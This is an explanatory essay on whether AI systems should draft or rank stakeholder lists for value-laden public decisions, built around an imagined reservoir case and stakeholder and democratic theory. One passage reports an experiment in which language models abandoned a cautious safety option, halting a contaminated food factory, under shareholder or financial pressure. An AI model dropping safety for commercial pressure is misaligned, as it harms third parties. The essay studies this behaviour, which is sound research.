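# Should AI systems decide who counts as a stakeholder in value-laden decisions?

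## What it means to decide who is a stakeholder

In the loosest sense, a stakeholder is anyone who stands to gain or lose from a decision. Public bodies, development banks and companies often list their stakeholders before they consult anyone, and the list shapes whom they invite, whose losses they estimate and whose objections they answer. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can now draft such a list from a short description of a project. Whether it should do so matters most for value-laden decisions. These trade some people's interests or values against others', so facts alone cannot settle them.

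Suppose a regional authority must decide whether to license a water company to build a reservoir in a river valley. Some farmers would gain irrigation and others would lose fields to the water. Villagers downstream worry about the river's flow in dry summers. Seasonal workers come each year to pick fruit and sleep in caravans on the farms, so they have no registered address and appear in no local record. Ratepayers across the region would each pay a few pounds. Future residents of the valley would inherit either the reservoir or a water shortage, and the river's wildlife would lose some of its habitat. The authority's planning officer asks an AI model for a list of stakeholders, reads it and signs it. The officer is then the approver, the person who answers for a list that someone or something else drafted.

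### Definitions and where they stop

Most definitions of a stakeholder go back to one that the management scholar R. Edward Freeman wrote for corporate executives. His *Strategic Management* (1984) defined a stakeholder as "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" what an organisation sets out to achieve. Managers have an obvious reason to consider groups that can affect the firm, such as unions and regulators. Freeman's reason for including affected groups was also strategic. Some groups that had no influence over firms twenty years earlier had since gained it, largely because firms had ignored the effects on them, so a prudent manager would pay attention to such groups early. Freeman put aside the question of whether all stakeholders have an equally legitimate claim on a firm's resources. On his account, terrorists count as stakeholders if they can disrupt the business.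 He also accepted that managers would in practice have to ignore groups with little or no impact on the company at the time.

That concession causes trouble when a public authority uses Freeman's definition. Future residents cannot put pressure on anyone in the valley today, wildlife never will, and the seasonal workers barely can. All of them fit the definition, but Freeman's practical advice would let a manager drop them. To keep them on the list for their own sake, the authority needs a moral reason, such as the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

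The word "stakeholder" has gained a moral sense since 1984. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, note that leaving stakeholders out of the design of AI systems now amounts to shirking an obligation to them. They also compare Freeman's wide definition with a narrow one, which covers only those whose support the organisation needs in order to exist. Under the narrow definition, the water company's investors and customers are stakeholders, but the villagers probably are not. An official who asks an AI model to "list the stakeholders" may therefore mean the people who could block the project or the people to whom the authority owes a hearing, and the wording does not show which.

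Value-sensitive design is a method for building human values into technology. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning call people and organisations direct stakeholders if they interact with a computer system or its output, and indirect stakeholders if the system affects them without that contact. Their example is the electronic medical record. Designers often considered doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers but gave too little thought to the privacy of patients, who never use the software.

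The distinction can change what researchers find out. In one project that Friedman and colleagues describe, people in an office watched live video of the plaza outside on a large screen in place of a window. The researchers realised early on that passers-by in the plaza, whom the camera filmed without their knowledge, also had a stake. They surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30 in depth. More women than men expressed concern about the invasion of privacy, which the team could not have learned from the heart rates it measured inside the office.

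In the reservoir case, the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders applies to the AI drafting tool as well as to the dam. The planning officer is a direct stakeholder in the tool. Anyone the tool leaves off the list is an indirect stakeholder, and may never learn that an AI model was involved.

All the broad definitions share a practical weakness. They have no natural stopping point, so somebody has to decide where to draw the line. Friedman and colleagues concede that for some designs one could probably count every human being as an indirect stakeholder. Their rule of thumb is to give priority to people who are strongly affected, and to large groups that are somewhat affected. This would include both the downstream villagers and the ratepayers, a diffuse group whose members each have too little at stake to organise. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion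 two decades later in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. They write that listing every indirect stakeholder can seem intractable and that no formula exists for choosing among them, though designers can ask who lacks a voice in the design, who is most likely to suffer harm, and who might benefit unintentionally.

### Four tasks under one name

"Deciding who the stakeholders are" can mean at least four things. Naming puts a group on the list. Ranking determines whose claims get attention first. Management scholars call this priority "salience", and in a well-known model it depends on power, legitimacy and urgency. Choosing a spokesperson determines whose account of the group's wishes the authority will accept. Weighing compares one group's interests with another's, such as a village's summer water with a few pounds added to each of several hundred thousand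 bills. Someone who writes a memo headed "key stakeholders" has already done some naming and some ranking, usually without separating the two.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, draws related distinctions for AI systems that would act on the combined ethical views of society. Their designers must settle standing (whose views are included), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum's subject is whose values an AI should follow, which differs from whose interests a planner should consider, but the distinction between standing and measurement carries over well. Whether future generations have standing is a separate question from how an AI could learn their values, which is a problem of measurement. An official who leaves future residents off the list because nobody can consult them has let the difficulty of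 finding a spokesperson determine whether they count as stakeholders.

Friedman and colleagues recommend advocates for groups whose members cannot represent themselves. Albrecht (2025), in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, proposes that AI agents help international organisations include communities they seldom hear from, such as people in conflict zones, the very young and the very old. Whether such an agent represents a community well or badly, someone must first have identified that community.

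The other three jobs depend on naming because each of them starts from the list. If the seasonal workers are listed with a low rank, a councillor can argue for a higher one. But workers who are not on the list have no rank to dispute, nobody looks for a spokesperson for them, and the tally of costs and benefits leaves them out. This has happened with real dams. *The World Commission on Dams report* estimates that dams have physically displaced 40 to 80 million people. Many of them were never recognised or counted as displaced, so they were not resettled or compensated.

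Baum uses the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car learns how to drive from its occupants' habits. The occupants like to arrive quickly, while everybody else would prefer less pollution. One study that Baum cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers program the vehicle. By having the car learn from the occupants alone, the designer has settled much of that trade-off before the car collects any data, and no method of combining the occupants' preferences will include everybody else's.

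Baum thinks a decision process cannot correct its own membership, at least not from a neutral starting point. A democracy can vote on who may vote, but some people must already have the right to vote on that question. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first gained the franchise when men voted to give it to them. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Baum concludes that designers cannot just "let the AI figure it out", and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) agrees that methods for adding up people's views seem unable to settle questions of standing. A present-day model will still produce an answer if asked who has a stake in a reservoir, but Baum's reasoning shows that the answer depends on choices people made earlier, in the training data, the instructions and the wording of the request, so handing the question to the model does not avoid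 those choices.

Naming stakeholders also determines how finely people are grouped. Listing "farmers" as one group hides the conflict between those who would gain irrigation and those whose fields would be flooded, and a good average outcome for the group could conceal the ruin of some members. Guidance for borrowers in the World Bank's *ESS10* (2018), its standard on stakeholder engagement, addresses this problem by advising that women, children, young people or the elderly may need to be treated as separate groups.

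The same standard shows how an institution can keep its first list open to correction. It divides stakeholders into people whom a project affects or is likely to affect and "other interested parties", such as regulators, unions and academics. The borrower drafts a list, discusses it with representatives and people who know the area, publishes a draft engagement plan, and asks stakeholders whether the list is accurate. People whom the borrower missed may join at any time. These safeguards are real, but they work best for people who hear about the draft, and the seasonal workers probably won't. Human authors don't always give their reasons, either. When the Bank Information Center (2021), a group that monitors development banks, reviewed a set of these plans, it found no explanation of why particular groups were listed and no sign that borrowers had used independent specialists to identify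 them. An AI draft should be compared with lists like these rather than with an ideal one.

### How much the AI decides

An authority can delegate more or less of the naming of stakeholders to AI. At the least, the planning officer writes the list and then asks a model who is missing. A bad suggestion wastes a minute or two of the officer's time, and every name on the human list stays there. This use of AI extends the World Bank's existing suggestion to check a list by searching news and social media. The Empty Chair study went further and let a model voice absent perspectives to people who were already deliberating.

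When a model drafts the stakeholder list for approval, it writes the list first and the officer then accepts, removes or adds entries. The officer formally has as much authority as before, but now has to notice what is missing from a document that looks finished, which is harder than judging a suggestion. How much control the officer keeps depends on how they review the draft, and an officer who signs without checking has in effect let the model decide who is on the list.

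When AI has the most control over who counts as a stakeholder, nobody approves a list, because the software never presents one as a separate decision. This happens when a program creates AI agents to represent the parties, and its choice of agents determines who is included. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) shows how closed such a group can be, although people chose the cast in that research simulation. The program shows each persona the text of a bill and the other parties' initial views of who is affected, and asks whether the persona is materially affected. Personas can then lobby one another in messages of up to 150 characters. The program ignores any actor outside the cast listed for each policy, so a persona can declare that it has no stake but cannot add a party that does.

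Human involvement later does not necessarily reopen the question of who counts as a stakeholder. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person debates a policy with simulated stakeholders, experts and devil's advocates, and can contest, add or revise arguments. This is a meaningful check on what the personas argue, but an official could correct every claim the farmers' persona makes about irrigation and still not think of the fruit pickers, who have no persona.

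### KITA AI, a working example

KITA AI, which a team from the United Nations University, AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria presented in September 2026, automates the whole sequence. It is designed to show policymakers who a policy affects and where those parties disagree, instead of pushing them towards one consensus answer (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, *KITA AI*, 2026). Its three modules run in order, and each reads from and adds to a shared transcript.

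The Agent Builder first turns a policy scenario into a set of personas, each with a demographic identity and a value system. In the implemented version, a language model proposes the relevant demographic dimensions and each persona's core values, or the user supplies them. An optional module can search the web for background beforehand. For the reservoir, the builder might return a company engineer committed to economic growth, an irrigating farmer, a downstream villager who cares most about fairness, and a conservationist.

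The personas then debate in the Debate Engine. Each proposal consists of a claim with supporting evidence and reasoning. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The engine maps the arguments as a graph and uses the graph to determine which proposals survive. If the personas don't reach agreement, the system reports the disagreement as a finding. Finally, the Report Engine analyzes the transcript through one or more value systems, including several philosophical traditions and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and writes a separate report for each.

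The roster matters a great deal under these rules, because an unanswered objection can defeat a proposal and only a persona on the roster can raise one. If the Agent Builder creates no persona for seasonal workers, the graph may contain no argument about their lost wages, and a plan that ignores those losses can pass as uncontested. The farmer's persona might mention the pickers, though most likely as a labour cost. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream", and write that the roster must therefore include at least "the prominent conflicting voices".

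Their tests might not reveal such a gap. One replays a past policy debate, with web searches limited to material from before it ended, to see whether the system reproduces the outcome. Another changes the original scenario and checks whether the proposals adapt. Both are sensible tests of the debate, but if the historical decision also overlooked a displaced community, a system that left that community off its roster could still reproduce the decision perfectly.

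How much KITA AI decides depends on its settings. If a user supplies the personas' identities and values, humans still do most of the naming. By default, the model proposes them, and the team describes no sign-off between the Agent Builder and the debate, so this setting is close to the heaviest degree of delegation. However, the team warns that the output is no substitute for consulting the population and that experts must interpret it.

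The minimum standard is harder to defend than the warning, even though a user may go well beyond it. If a missing voice really is lost for good, the voices that most need protection at this stage are the ones a builder is likely to miss, and those are seldom prominent. The water company and the conservationists would easily count as prominent, but the fruit pickers, the ratepayers and the future residents might not, however much they stood to lose. Prominence measures how much attention a group already gets, so a builder that stops at the minimum has used a ranking of groups to decide which ones to name.

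## Power, legitimacy and urgency: the salience model

Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published the salience model in 1997 in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*. They began with Freeman's wide definition of a stakeholder and sorted the groups it covers by power, legitimacy and urgency. The more of these attributes a manager perceives in a group, the more salient the group is.

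### Three attributes and seven classes

Power is one party's ability to impose its will on another. It can rest on force, on money and other material resources, or on symbolic resources such as prestige and publicity. The water company in the reservoir case has money, and a conservation charity with good press contacts has publicity.

Legitimacy is a widely shared perception that a party's actions are proper by the norms of its society. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which applies the salience model to AI supply chains, separates legitimacy from power because criminals can have influence without any legitimate claim. To be urgent, a claim must be both time-sensitive and critical to the party making it.

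If each attribute is either present or absent, there are eight combinations. A party with none of the three is not a stakeholder, which leaves seven classes. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call parties with one attribute latent and parties with two expectant, and they expect managers to give the most attention to parties with all three.

| Class | Attributes | Example from the reservoir case |
|---|---|---|
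| Dormant | Power | A national newspaper that could turn the public against the dam but has shown no interest |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Ratepayers; future residents |
| Demanding | Urgency | A caller who rings the office daily with a grievance unrelated to the dam |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Farmers who would gain irrigation and can afford to wait for it |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Saboteurs who threaten to wreck the diggers |
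| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Downstream villagers; wildlife; seasonal workers, if the officer knows of them |
| Definitive | All three | The water company; farmers who would lose fields; conservation groups |

These placements are judgements about an imaginary valley, and a planning officer could dispute several of them. The ratepayers have a fair claim not to overpay, but a few pounds is critical to hardly any of them. They have many votes between them and would have real power if they organised. A newspaper campaign about water bills could make them definitive stakeholders within a week, even if the bills stayed the same.

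Future residents are in the same class as the ratepayers, but for a different reason. A water shortage could matter enormously to them, yet they cannot press for an answer by Friday. One could object that their claim is time-sensitive whether or not anyone presses it, because the decision is being made now and is hard to reverse. On that reading, they would be dependent stakeholders.

The 1997 article counts wildlife among stakeholders. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, local residents, sea mammals, birds and the natural environment had urgent and legitimate claims but could not enforce them. Mitchell, Agle and Wood classed them as dependent stakeholders because they needed a powerful party, such as the state government or the courts, to take up their cause. The valley's conservation groups might do this for the otters, but nobody has an obvious reason to do it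 for the fruit pickers.

The seasonal workers are the hardest to classify. If the water covers the orchards, they lose their wages and the ground where they park their caravans, so their claim looks both legitimate and urgent. But the model classifies people by what the manager perceives, so their classification can change even though their loss stays the same. An officer who regards them as outsiders with no standing in the valley perceives only urgency and puts them in the demanding class, whose members the 1997 article compares to mosquitoes buzzing in managers' ears. An officer who has never heard of them leaves them out altogether.

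Groups can also change class through their own actions. Ajmani and colleagues mention Reddit's volunteer moderators, who closed more than 8,000 of its forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. In the model's terms, a dependent group gained power by withholding something the company needed. Fruit pickers could try withholding their labour at harvest time, but only if they knew the authority was considering a reservoir.

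### What surveys of managers found

Agle and Mitchell, who helped develop the model, tested it with Sonnenfeld in *Who matters to CEOs?* (1999). They used data from the chief executives of 80 large American firms on the three attributes, the salience of stakeholders and the executives' own values, and compared these with the firms' performance. They found strong support for the link between the attributes and salience, and some significant relationships among executives' values, salience and the firms' social performance. They detected no link between salience and financial performance.

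Executives rated both the stakeholders' attributes and their importance, so the two sets of ratings are not independent. Someone who cares a lot about employees may rate them as powerful, legitimate, urgent and important all at once. The survey also found no link between salience and financial performance. With only 80 firms, it could easily have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't support the claim that ranking stakeholders by salience improves financial performance.

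Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, essentially repeated the survey with small-business managers, and their results partly matched the original. Fernández Gago and Nieto Antolín, in *Stakeholder salience in corporate environmental strategy* (2004), asked environmental managers at 277 Spanish manufacturers how they perceived stakeholders' power, legitimacy, urgency and salience. Like the original survey, both studies rely on managers' reports, so they provide evidence of how managers rank the groups they have in mind but very little about groups they never considered.

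### From getting attention to deserving it

Mitchell, Agle and Wood distinguished the normative question of whom managers should consider as stakeholders from the descriptive question of whom they in fact attend to. Salience is their answer to the descriptive question. Using it as advice requires assuming that the attributes that attract a manager's attention also give a group a claim to that attention.

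The premise is plausible for legitimacy, though the model measures perceived legitimacy. When only men could vote, many of them considered women's claim to the vote improper, but that perception was no argument against the claim. The premise holds partly for urgency. A critical need usually strengthens a claim, whereas a deadline mostly affects when an authority should deal with it.

The premise fails on the attribute of power. Farmers whose orchards would be flooded and the workers who pick the fruit both have legitimate and urgent claims, but the farmers rank higher because they can hire a lawyer. The pickers may even lose a larger share of their income, but the classification doesn't record the size of a loss. A simple count of attributes also ranks villagers worried about their summer water equally with saboteurs, because both groups have two.

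There is still a sensible case for attending to power. Landowners and companies can delay a project for years, and a plan that ignores them may never get built, which would leave the villagers and ratepayers no better off. Powerful people can also represent others, and *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) notes that politicians and officials may be legitimate proxies for marginalised groups. These are good reasons to talk to powerful parties early, but they don't justify valuing a pound of the company's losses above a pound of a picker's wages.

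### Criticisms and repairs

Critics object that the attributes depend on the manager's perception. Mitchell, Agle and Wood intended this, because managers act on what they perceive, so an accurate account of power that no manager shared would not predict what they do. Later work pays more attention to the managers and their firms. In the 1999 survey, Agle and colleagues examined executives' values alongside the attributes. Jones, Felps and Bigley refine the theory by describing five company cultures, from an "agency" culture of individual self-interest to a fully other-regarding altruist culture. This should improve predictions, because an altruist firm and a self-interested one may respond differently to the same powerless group. A salience ranking therefore reflects the organisation that made it as well as the groups it ranks.

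A related worry is that the model lets power outweigh legitimacy. It partly guards against this, because a group with power alone is classed as dormant and ranks below a dependent group. But among groups whose claims are equally legitimate and urgent, power decides the order. Legitimacy is also the hardest of the three attributes to establish. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* applied the model to AI supply chains and concentrated on power and urgency, because such chains are new and lack settled ways of conferring legitimacy. That is a candid choice for a new field, but it leaves out the attribute that most distinguished the villagers from the saboteurs.

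The most serious objection to using the model to draw up a stakeholder list is that it leaves out marginal groups. The 1997 article does advise managers to watch latent groups, since these may acquire further attributes. This advice is useful for ratepayers, who could organise. But future residents and otters will never acquire power of their own, so a manager who watches only for rising threats has no reason to consider them.

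Several later frameworks have changed the criteria to address this. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* adds harm to the three attributes, which would record what the pickers stand to lose. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, keeps the name "stakeholder salience analysis" but changes its content. Assessors ask which groups are most and least powerful, whose influence is limited, who has the greatest needs and whose rights the system may affect, so a lack of power becomes a reason to examine a group more closely. The fruit pickers could rank near the top of such an analysis, but only if the assessors had identified them as stakeholders before it began.

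In *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years*, Wood, Mitchell and colleagues (2018) traced the most influential work that followed their original article and compared the problems it faced in 1997 with those it faces now. They say that explaining how managers identify stakeholders remains a challenge. Agle and colleagues had already concluded from their survey of executives that normative stakeholder theory needed more work, which a better measure of salience would not supply.

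### The divine alien legislator

Being affected seems a better reason than power for counting someone as a stakeholder, and the all-affected principle makes it the basis for having a say. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) ask whether being affected is even necessary. They question value-sensitive design's definition of stakeholders, which covers people who interact with a system and people it affects. They take this definition to mean that designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder.

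Ajmani and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend, for judges to use in sentencing. The owner of a private prison easily meets the definition, since software that overestimates reoffending would fill more cells. They think designers should not have to value the owner's perspective, so they call the definition too wide.

Legislators present the opposite problem. They make the policy that governs the software, but they never use it, and it may not affect them in any meaningful way. The risk that angry voters might remove them could give some legislators a stake, but not one with a seat for life. Legislators might also stand trial someday, but so might everyone, and counting that as a stake would give a corrupt legislator a greater one than an honest legislator.

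To rule out such replies, Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected to make policy for them. It lives light-years away, nothing on Earth can affect it, and it doesn't care what happens here, but it can hear policy questions and give its view. Many people would think the designers ought to consider that view. If they are right, and if only stakeholders' views deserve consideration, someone can be a stakeholder without being affected.

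The argument depends heavily on the second "if". Suppose a national minister, who lives far from the valley and drinks other water, must approve the reservoir licence. The planning officer certainly has to consult the minister. It would be natural to say that the minister has authority over the decision but no stake in it, and that officials consult some people, such as engineers, for reasons other than their stakes. Anyone who accepts this can still require stakeholders to be affected by the decision, while giving up the idea that only stakeholders' perspectives count. The alien example is also consistent with Freeman's definition, which includes anyone who *can affect* the outcome, because the alien has full power to decide whether courts may use the software.

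Ajmani and colleagues instead propose testing legitimacy by whether the system has a moral or contractual obligation to the person. They assume that it owes the prison owner nothing beyond basic human rights, so they exclude the owner. They readmit the alien because the people elected it. But the election shows only that the alien may decide, and they never explain why the system would therefore owe the alien anything. The duty to heed an elected legislator might well be owed to the voters.

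"Legitimacy" has had three meanings so far. For Mitchell, Agle and Wood, it is a perception that a party's conduct is proper. In the proposed test it is an obligation owed to someone, and in the alien's case it is the authority to decide. The fruit pickers have no such authority and may not be seen as acting properly, but the body making the decision could still owe them a hearing. An official or a language model told to list "legitimate stakeholders" could apply any of the three meanings.

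### When an AI system does the ranking

An official could tell an AI model to rank stakeholders by salience. *A Novel Approach in Calculating Stakeholder priority in Requirements Elicitation* (2018) describes one way to do this for software projects. Its method rates stakeholders as low, moderate or high in salience according to whether they have one, two or three attributes. It then calculates a weight for each stakeholder and averages these to set each group's priority. A language model could produce a table of these results for the reservoir in seconds.

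A system that followed the instruction would rank the company above the pickers, because the instruction gives weight to power. Better data would not correct this, because the error is using a description of whose claims get managers' attention to decide whose claims matter. The officer would do better to ask for power, legitimacy and urgency in separate columns, with no total. A councillor could then see that the landowners' ability to sue affects the project's prospects, and that it was the only thing putting them above the pickers.

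An AI system might also rank stakeholders by salience without being told to. Powerful groups may appear more often in the texts a language model learns from, which could lead the model to treat them as the parties that matter. A similar problem can arise when software analyses documents about a particular project. *Stakeholder Suite* (2025) describes an AI tool that maps the actors, topics and arguments in public debates. Its developers tested it on several energy infrastructure projects. Such tools rely on the traces that stakeholders leave in sources such as social media, press releases and meeting minutes. The software could therefore pick up the water company from its press releases and the villagers if they speak at a meeting, but it would have no data on workers who do neither.

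The closest test of learned salience is *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), which compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The base version was trained only to continue text, while the other was also trained to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Park gave both versions eight business decisions, such as cutting costs or moving a factory, with a short request from each of five parties: shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. Each version ranked the parties 50 times per decision, or 400 times in all. The order of the parties varied at random.

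The base version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its rankings. Park also converted ranks into weights, giving five points for first place down to one for last and dividing by the total of fifteen. Equal treatment would give every party 0.200. Shareholders got 0.279, an average rank of about 1.8. After the further training, shareholders came first in only 28 per cent of rankings, while customers rose from 8 to 42 per cent. The remaining three parties together went from 23 to 30 per cent.

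The base version's preference for shareholders fits the hypothesis, since the model presumably learned it from its training text. But Park did not measure how often each party appeared in that text, and business writing may put shareholders first because its writers think they should come first. The further training mostly moved first place from one commercially powerful party to another. Park also supplied all five parties in advance, so the experiment tested how the model ranked them, not whether it would leave any out. It therefore remains a hypothesis that powerful groups crowd weaker ones off an AI-drafted list merely because they appear more often in training text.

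Evidence from American rulemaking bears indirectly on the hypothesis. Federal agencies invite public comment on proposed rules, and *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared comments written by language models with real ones on 558 sets of proposals. When an AI comment and a human comment addressed the same point, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with government commenters 47 per cent of the time and with labour unions 26 per cent. GPT-5 had a smaller gap, agreeing with industry 68 per cent of the time and with unions 61 per cent. The unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, though less so than with the models. The models may also have missed much of what unions care about, since about three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, against 6 per cent of the models' claims. Spangher and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the models' default position,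 which follows the procedural and economic framing that industry and government commenters use. That fits the hypothesis, but the study compared comments, not stakeholder lists, and could not include groups that never filed a comment.

An officer who distrusts a model's default ranking might try to correct it in the prompt. Park doubts that prompting can do much, based on a second experiment with 20 two-way choices, such as whether to halt a food factory when contamination is rising but still legal. Park added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors to test whether a model would abandon the cautious option it had favoured. The base Llama did so in 20 of 30 cases and the further-trained version in 5 of 57. GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. But all of the pressure was towards commercial goals and away from things like safety, honesty and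 the welfare of third parties. A model that keeps the cautious option under pressure from shareholders might still move the fruit pickers up its ranking when an officer asks, which Park did not test.

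## Being affected as the ground for a say

The fruit pickers have no power over the reservoir, but it could cost them their wages. Under the all-affected principle, that entitles them to some influence over the decision. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to the law code of the emperor Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Its modern form comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general principle, but he saw that it had awkward results. Under it, people who pay more tax might deserve more influence. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his own people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

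People can have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray also count speaking at a public meeting, having a union negotiate for them, and rules that require officials to review how their decisions affect people. A place on a stakeholder list usually brings this weaker kind of influence.

One common reason for the principle is that people with a say can protect their interests. Another is self-government. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) bases this second reason on personal autonomy, the idea that people should direct their own lives and share in making the collective decisions that shape them. People's interests can be protected without self-government, as they would be if a conscientious officer protected the pickers' wages without ever speaking to them. Otters also have interests to protect, but self-government can't be a reason to include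 them.

### Whelan's regress

As Baum noted, a group cannot vote on its own membership without first deciding who votes. If people disputed whether ratepayers may vote on the reservoir, holding an earlier vote to settle it would raise the same problem, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan, who named the boundary problem in 1983, concluded that "no procedural escape is possible" and that democratic theory cannot settle its own boundaries. The problem also arises in ordinary politics, as when Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges in which only city residents could vote, although many people drove in regularly from the suburbs.

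Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, replies that Whelan assumes a vote must determine who is affected. We could instead work out which effects on people's lives matter and then study what each option would do. Utilitarians, who want to maximise well-being, don't define it by asking which definition would maximise it, and democrats can likewise defend an account of "affected" by argument rather than by vote. Arrhenius also distinguishes an ideal from a method for making decisions. Whelan objected that the principle would require a new electorate for every decision. Nobody could arrange that, but we can still judge existing arrangements by how close they come to it.

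This refutes the charge that the principle is logically impossible. But somebody at the authority still has to choose an account of "affected" and apply it, and Arrhenius accepts that reasonable people will disagree about the right one. He suggests that a vote on the definition should ideally involve everyone. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, an earlier draft, he had thought that including everybody would end Whelan's regress, but he later withdrew the claim because nothing guarantees that each round of voting would include more people than the last. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests a more modest procedure in which fifteen people picked at random choose who writes a constitution. Similar lotteries have become a practical answer to the boundary problem.

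### How "the affected" becomes everyone

Robert Goodin's 2007 argument starts from a different difficulty. Suppose the authority could put the reservoir in our valley or the next one, and gives a say only to people the decision actually affects. The affected farmers will be those in whichever valley it chooses. So nobody can know which farmers should take part until the authority has decided, but its decision may depend on which farmers take part.

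The obvious remedy is to include everyone whom either option would affect, which means the farmers of both valleys. But somebody also chose those options, and the authority could have considered others, such as building a desalination plant on the coast, which would affect the fishing villages there, or spending the money on schools. The people these plans would affect have an interest in what gets onto the agenda, so they should have a say in that too. Since any money or time used for one purpose could be used for another, the number of people who should have a say keeps growing. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) quotes Goodin's conclusion that, ideally, nearly every human being would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

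Goodin knew that this was impractical. *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2016) recounts that he was willing to limit the principle to people who would *probably* be affected, though this narrows it only somewhat. His second-best arrangement was a limited world government that would hear appeals from people harmed by states in which they had no vote. Failing that, international law could oblige those states to pay compensation.

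Arrhenius thinks the argument can stop much earlier. He counts a person as affected if the available options differ in value for that person. Suppose one policy gives group X ten units of benefit and leaves group Y ten units worse off, while another gives X five and leaves Y as it was. Group Y has ten units at stake whichever policy wins, so we can include it before anyone decides. People with nothing at stake in this choice have no say, and those less likely to be affected can have less influence. This breaks Goodin's circle, but only once someone has fixed the options. The fishing villages have nothing at stake in the choice between two valleys, but they would have had a great deal at stake if the officer had added desalination as an option.

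Koenig-Archibugi argues that "upstream" decisions restrict what later decision-makers can do, and so reduce the number of people their decisions can affect. If parliament has already ruled out desalination, the regional authority need not consult the fishing villages, although parliament should have. He applied this to child labour policy, from how child labour became a global problem to a project in villages in northern India, where he interviewed parents. At each stage, research could identify the people affected by the options that remained. Anyone drafting a list of stakeholders can use this approach by asking what the authority is still free to decide, but it helps the fishing villages only if somebody consulted them at the earlier stage.

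Lagerspetz draws a harsher lesson from Goodin. People liked the all-affected principle because they hoped to use it to draw boundaries, and an ideal without boundaries cannot serve that purpose. We also cannot just choose the largest feasible group, because if a worldwide vote on the reservoir is a bad idea, a national vote may be bad for the same reasons.

Lagerspetz also thinks that including too many people does harm. Goodin expected that if a million unaffected people could vote on a decision that affects a thousand, the million would vote more or less at random, so their votes would cancel out and leave the thousand in control. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote from prejudice or from a wish to run other people's lives. The decision about the valley would then depend on what the rest of the country thought of farmers.

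### Subjection, affinity and no rule at all

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those whom a decision binds or coerces. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who appealed to this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. In the valley, the principle clearly covers the farmers whom the authority would force to sell their land. It may not cover the villagers, who could lose their summer water without being ordered to do anything.

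How far the rival principle extends depends on what "bound" means. Arrhenius describes someone who spends a fortnight in South Africa each year and must obey its laws while there. The fruit pickers are in a similar position, and it is unclear whether obeying the law for a few months a year would earn them a say. South African law also arguably binds everyone on Earth, since anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted. On that reading, the rival principle extends as far as Goodin's. Koenig-Archibugi adds that whom a government coerces depends on who makes its decisions, so the rival principle is circular in the same way. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the principle works best as part of the all-affected principle, with legal subjection as one way of being affected.

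The affinity principle gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. It would probably favour families who have lived in the valley for generations and exclude the pickers. Its weakness is that decisions can also harm people who don't share those ties. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, with the whole city within forty kilometres. Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the choice of site, though Arrhenius thinks they would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

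Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), doubts that any of these principles could cover every decision. She separates who should decide from how they should decide and what they should conclude. In an example she takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a woman choosing whom to marry deeply affects the suitors she rejects, but they should have no part in the choice. Similarly, a university's choice of lecturer matters most to the candidates, but putting them on the hiring committee would be absurd. In her view, who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice and on local circumstances.

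Defenders of the all-affected principle can answer the marriage case by pointing out that influence comes in many forms and amounts. Arrhenius says the woman should have a veto, but the suitors may still plead their case and send flowers, which she may ignore. Valentini replies that, even setting aside individual and group rights, a good department might let all its members choose a lecturer or leave the choice to a committee with outside experts. The all-affected principle fits a vote of the whole department, but it doesn't explain why a committee can be equally acceptable.

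I find her point about *how* to decide more useful for a stakeholder list than the dispute over who decides.

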